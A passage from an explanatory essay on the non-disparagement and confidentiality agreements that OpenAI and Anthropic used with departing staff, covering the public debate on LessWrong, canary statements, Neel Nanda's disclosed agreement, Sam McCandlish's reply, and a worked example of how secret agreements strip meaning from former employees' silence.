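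Todor Markov, a former employee who later opposed the restructuring, was blunter in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025). He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied directly to employees about how much he knew. Markov's job at Anthropic may have biased him, but he made the accusation in a formal court filing. Altman more likely than not knew about the pressure in at least general terms, though no published document confirms this or rules it out.

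### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman first said that worried former employees could contact him. On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It then wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so the assurance covered Kokotajlo.

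In these messages, OpenAI told some people that it was "releasing" them from the clause and others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Companies can change their intentions, and under the release's own terms, only a document signed by both sides can amend it. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation group METR, had signed the release when she left OpenAI and was unsure what legal force her email had.

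OpenAI also kept control of the tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which leaves open whether they could be excluded for what they had signed or said. Piper thought the withdrawal was a huge step forward, but wanted OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

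### Whether the agreements were enforceable

Most people who discussed the law thought OpenAI would have had trouble enforcing the non-disparagement clause. The hiring papers required "a" general release without saying what would be in it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that this meant either that OpenAI could write in any terms it liked, or that it could demand only an ordinary waiver of claims, in which case it had no right to insist on silence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, relying on press reports of the contracts, argued that contract law generally requires each side to give something in return for new terms, and that OpenAI was offering people what they already had.

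OpenAI's best answer is that employees accepted from the start that they would keep their units only if they signed a release. That may justify the waiver of claims, but it doesn't explain why they also had to promise never to criticise the company.

Habryka also looked into the law. A LessWrong reader who suggested checking cases to see which clauses hold up pointed to him as someone already doing it. The most relevant labour-law precedent in these discussions is *McLaren Macomb* (372 NLRB No. 58), which a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cited, though no comment known to be Habryka's does. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered severance, meaning money beyond what workers had already earned, in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The board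 held that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful.

The ruling would have given former OpenAI staff only limited help. It protects employees who talk about their pay and working conditions or act together to improve them, and it generally does not cover managers such as Leike. A researcher who said OpenAI was reckless about human extinction might not be protected. OpenAI's release also exempted these labour rights, so the company could have argued that it had already respected them. The same commenter cited a California law that protects people who disclose unlawful conduct at work, but neglecting safety research is not usually illegal.

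The release sent disputes to arbitration and required the arbitrator to make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, so few people would have wanted to test it. Even someone with an excellent legal case might have decided to keep quiet if most of their savings were in OpenAI units.

### Canary statements

Secrecy made the problem worse, because nobody could tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not allowed to voice them. Habryka responded with the canary statement on his LessWrong profile. Other users added canary statements too, and at least one replaced a longer statement of their own with Habryka's wording.

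The idea comes from internet and telephone companies. The US government can order them to hand over customers' data and forbid them to mention the order. Some companies therefore published a notice, called a warrant canary, saying they had never received such an order. If an order came, they could take the notice down without saying why. This relies on courts being much less willing to make people lie than to make them keep quiet.

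In late May 2024 a group of LessWrong users adapted the idea of a warrant canary for OpenAI. They listed its former employees, estimated that more than 500 might have signed the agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. At least 12 people on the original list had worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. The group asked anyone who was free of the agreement to say so. Unlike a warrant canary, this didn't require an earlier statement. If most former employees announced that they were free, the silence of the rest would be stronger evidence that they were still bound.

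Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and two other people reported that they had never signed an agreement, and Barnes reported that she had been released from hers. The group took all four off its list of people to worry about. Another man, who had left OpenAI in its early years, received an email freeing him to criticise the company. He thought he was still forbidden to mention that the agreement had existed, so he had to write back and ask permission to say he was free.

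Canaries have weaknesses. A private contract might in theory require someone to leave a false statement up, although it is hard to imagine OpenAI suing a person for failing to lie. An undated statement may be years out of date, so one user suggested adding the month and promising to update it yearly. Habryka's wording could also be used truthfully by someone who had a non-disparagement agreement but was free to acknowledge it.

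### Whether silence meant anything

Jacob Hilton, who had by then left OpenAI, thought the canary group had misread the contract. One clause prohibited interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. The group took this to forbid anything that might make the company less valuable, which would include supporting many regulations. Hilton thought the clause was meant to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the text better, and the group added a note to the post saying he might be right.

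Hilton also argued that most policy and evaluation jobs don't involve criticising companies, and that people in them usually have good reasons to avoid it. But he called the agreements "highly inappropriate", and disclosed that he had been under one until recently and still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Others replied that such jobs occasionally do require someone to say that a company is behaving dangerously, and that the public should know if that person could lose money by doing so. One commenter wanted evidence that an agreement had changed what a particular person said before calling it a breach of trust. Such evidence would rarely exist, because outsiders can't tell whether someone is silent because of a contract or because they have nothing to say. It seems fairer to expect people to disclose the agreement when they take the job, or to turn the job down if they can't.

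Barnes's account suggests the agreements only partly explain the silence. She said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism. She thought people stayed quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over research partners and former colleagues, and researchers' wish to seem neutral. But she had sold her units in 2023, so she had less to lose than many others.

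Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone it said it would. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand later told her they had been released, as did many others, and nobody had told her otherwise. Most people who got the email didn't announce it. Hilton suggested that some were still deciding what to say and that others wanted to avoid a public controversy.

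Arithmetic supports her. Suppose OpenAI released 90% of those who had signed, and 5% of the people it released said so publicly. The chance that a silent person is free would still be about 89.5%, so silence is almost no evidence that someone is still bound. If 80% of released people spoke up, that chance would fall to about 64%. Canaries therefore work only when most people who can post one do so, and few did in 2024.

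A member of the canary group replied that the silence of people in policy and evaluation jobs was still surprising, since they had the most reason to clear up doubts about their independence. That is a fair point about those few people, but their silence doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. People with mutual agreements were the more certain exceptions. Piper said they included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic.

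## Habryka's claim that Anthropic used similar agreements

In mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He was confident because of private information he couldn't share. According to him, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and to keep the promise secret. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do, but he thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad". He found this especially sad in a company that says its employees hold it accountable.

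An Anthropic employee, who had reread their own contract a few days earlier and found no such term, took his first sentence to mean that the company asked this of everyone. Habryka then added "at least some". He deliberately used "employee" for both current and former staff, because a narrower word would have made his sources easier to identify. For the same reason, he wouldn't guess how many times Anthropic had done this.

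Another reader, who opposed what Anthropic was doing but still wanted people to keep their promises, worried that Habryka's source had broken a contract. Habryka would neither confirm nor deny that his source was under such a contract. So at first readers had only his word for his claim about Anthropic, as they had with his accusations against Leverage Research.

### What current and former staff reported

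A current Anthropic employee wrote that the company had never offered them such an agreement and that they would refuse one that they had to keep secret. James Payor commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that assurances from current staff were weak evidence, because OpenAI had used its leverage on departing employees and kept this from everyone else.

A better witness, who had left Anthropic in June 2023, said they were not under any such agreement. A reader objected that Kokotajlo could truthfully say the same about OpenAI, since he had refused to sign. The former Anthropic employee then added that Anthropic had never offered them one. This shows that Anthropic did not ask everyone to sign, but Habryka hadn't claimed that it did.

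Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. Anthropic paid him cash for signing and did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned, though he had no equity to lose. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement. Nanda had not objected to the non-disparagement terms. He wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered turning the money down.

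Nanda later published the agreement's two main clauses. One barred him and Anthropic from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about each other, with exceptions for reporting crimes and for whistleblowing protected by British law. The other required both to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda did not think Habryka was referring to him. If Nanda was right, Anthropic had made at least two agreements of this kind.

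### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to Habryka in the same thread. He posted from a new, unverified account, but Jack Clark, another founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was Anthropic's official position. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong includes the reply and some of the responses to it.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing equity by criticising the company. But it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had come to think this conflicted with its mission, and since 1 June it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against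 people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

This confirmed much of what Habryka had claimed. Anthropic had routinely offered departing people money in exchange for not criticising it. By McCandlish's account, the company began changing its contracts ten days after OpenAI announced its own withdrawal and before Habryka's post, so Habryka probably didn't cause that change. But one reader asked why Anthropic hadn't spoken up when the news about OpenAI broke, instead of waiting for Habryka to draw attention to it. The question is fair, because changing the standard contract doesn't release people who have already signed the old one. Nanda was still bound when the thread began, and Anthropic released him only after he asked.

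The sharpest disagreement was over the word "unclear". McCandlish had said people were free to disclose their agreements, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier ones were "unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie?", because the agreements he knew of clearly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Nanda said his had been very explicit too, but he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it. Another commenter thought "unclear" was an acceptable word for a spokesperson to use, and that Habryka had already won.

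The clause Nanda published supports Habryka on the facts, since a promise to keep an agreement's existence confidential seems clear. It doesn't show that McCandlish was lying, because he may have been thinking of other contracts or relying on what colleagues had told him. But his wording made the agreements sound less secret than at least one of them was.

A LessWrong user called aysja wrote that the answer did not address Habryka's two main points, the secrecy and the money, and asked whether Anthropic had offered the terms to everyone who left. Nanda asked whether the company still meant to enforce existing promises on subjects other than safety. Habryka asked how Anthropic could call these "narrow cases" if it had put the clause in every severance agreement. Someone pointed out that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, which would make "narrow cases" more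 accurate. McCandlish never said whether Anthropic had also offered severance to people who resigned.

In his only other comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Everyone was now free to say they had signed one, whatever the contract said. Habryka still wanted a plain, on-the-record statement that Anthropic had asked people to sign such agreements. He didn't get one, but McCandlish's refusal to deny it and Nanda's account leave no serious doubt that Anthropic had done so.

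McCandlish also said that Anthropic would honour its own obligations under these agreements, including mutual ones. OpenAI had instead kept both sides bound by mutual agreements. Nanda's agreement was mutual, and Anthropic released him from all of it, not just on safety matters. It remained unclear whether others who had signed were free to criticise the company on every subject.

### What Anthropic has promised since

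Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, now restricts non-disparagement agreements. The version in force since July 2026 commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must allow people to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

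That rules out the kind of secrecy Habryka objected to, but still lets Anthropic pay people not to criticise it on subjects other than safety. The boundary is uncertain, because a former employee might consider misleading a legislator or breaking a promise to investors a safety concern, and the company might disagree. The policy is also voluntary and often revised. The version history published by Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, before the one in July. Changes need the board's approval, and Anthropic has promised to publish them, so people could find out if it dropped the commitment.

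McCandlish had also pointed to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. An employee explained in the thread that reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish himself, or else to Daniela Amodei, a board member and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Readers wanted someone more independent to receive them. The 2026 policy offers staff more than one recipient, and these must include a board member when the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. That may help staff raise problems, but it gives the public no information unless the company publishes it.

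### Pressure on the employee

The main objection to Habryka's comparison is that Anthropic offered departing employees extra money, while OpenAI threatened to take away what they already had. One commenter called these "hugely different". A person who refused Anthropic's severance would keep everything they had earned, whereas Kokotajlo expected that refusing OpenAI's agreement would cost his family most of its wealth.

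A commenter with a start-up added that such clauses were ordinary. They had received two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both included non-disparagement clauses and clauses keeping the terms confidential. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated for the commenter that 70% to 80% of start-ups used non-disparagement clauses and 80% to 90% used confidentiality clauses. Those figures are only a chatbot's guess, but several people in other discussions described similar contracts. Someone at Wave, another company that uses them, thought they had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases, but the discussion had made this person wonder whether to change them.

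Companies have understandable reasons for these terms. A dismissed employee may give a one-sided account, and the employer often can't answer without revealing private information or inviting a lawsuit. Keeping the amount paid secret also stops the next person from demanding the same. Another commenter accepted these reasons but thought a much narrower contract would be enough. The company could pay someone not to complain about being fired, while leaving them free to say that they had signed the contract and to criticise the company years later on the basis of public information.

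The LessWrong user kave would think somewhat better of Anthropic if a lawyer had included the clauses in a first draft and no employee had ever objected than if the company's leaders had insisted on them. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that at least one employee did ask to remove the promise and that Anthropic refused. The post gave no names or documents, so it is weaker evidence than Nanda's account.

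Anthropic's defenders are right that it put less pressure on people than OpenAI did. Anthropic paid for Nanda's lawyer, while OpenAI rushed people and threatened their equity. Someone who has just lost a job can still find a cash offer hard to refuse, but refusing it does not put their savings at risk.

### Loss of information to the public

Habryka's comparison, however, was about public discussion, and an outsider loses the same information whether a former employee keeps quiet in exchange for new money or to protect money they already had. To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose that some of a company's former employees are satisfied with its approach to safety and the others are worried. Without any agreements, 90% of the satisfied ones say nothing in public, and so do 40% of the worried ones. Satisfied people are then 2.25 times as likely as worried ones to be silent, so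 an outsider who first thought a former employee equally likely to be satisfied or worried should put the chance that a silent one is satisfied at about 69%.

Now suppose that all the worried employees sign non-disparagement agreements, which raises their rate of silence to 90%. Satisfied employees are silent as often as before, since they had little to criticise. Silence is now equally common in both groups, so an outsider learns nothing from it, and the chance stays at 50%.

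If only some of the worried employees sign, the loss is smaller:

| Worried employees who sign | Worried employees who stay silent | How far silence favours "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2.25 to 1 |
| 10% | 45% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 65% | About 1.4 to 1 |
| All | 90% | 1 to 1 |

The calculation also shows why secrecy matters. If people could say that they had signed, outsiders could ignore their silence and still learn from everyone else's. When the agreements are secret, outsiders have to discount everyone's silence a little, without knowing by how much. Anyone unaware of the agreements will keep treating silence as reassuring when it isn't. One commenter called the secrecy "much more insidious" than the promise not to criticise, and for the public that seems right.

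Habryka's comparison therefore holds for each person who signed, but the total effect depends on how many people signed. The canary group estimated that more than 500 people might have signed at OpenAI. Nobody has published a number for Anthropic. The known evidence is Nanda's agreement, at least one other if Nanda was right about Habryka's source, McCandlish's statement that the terms were standard in severance, and one person who left without being offered any. This is consistent with a much smaller share of former staff having signed than at OpenAI.

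Even a small share of signers could matter if they were disproportionately critical of the company. Severance goes mostly to people a company dismisses, and they may be more critical than average. In the example, suppose half of all former employees are worried and one in ten of all former employees signs. If every signer is worried, 20% of the worried group has signed, and silence favours "satisfied" by only 1.8 to 1.

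The difference in pressure also affects how many people sign. Almost everyone signs when refusing could cost them most of their savings, while more people can afford to refuse a severance payment. So the way a company pays for silence matters to the public, even though it makes no difference once someone has signed. Habryka is right that the secret agreements are "similarly bad" in how they affect the meaning of one person's silence. But the evidence doesn't establish that the two companies' agreements had similarly bad effects overall, and OpenAI's probably did more damage.

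What Nanda said once he was free to speak gives some idea of what the public had been missing. He was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended safety jobs there to friends. His biggest criticism was that the company seemed willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between companies, without clearly explaining how its position had changed. This criticism is mild, but it's close to Habryka's own complaint about the AI companies, and it carries more weight from someone who had worked at Anthropic and mostly liked it.

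Former employees who own shares have a reason not to damage the company's value, even without any contract. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. His resignation shows that someone could leave Anthropic in 2026 and criticise it loudly, but not how freely people with a large vested stake would speak.
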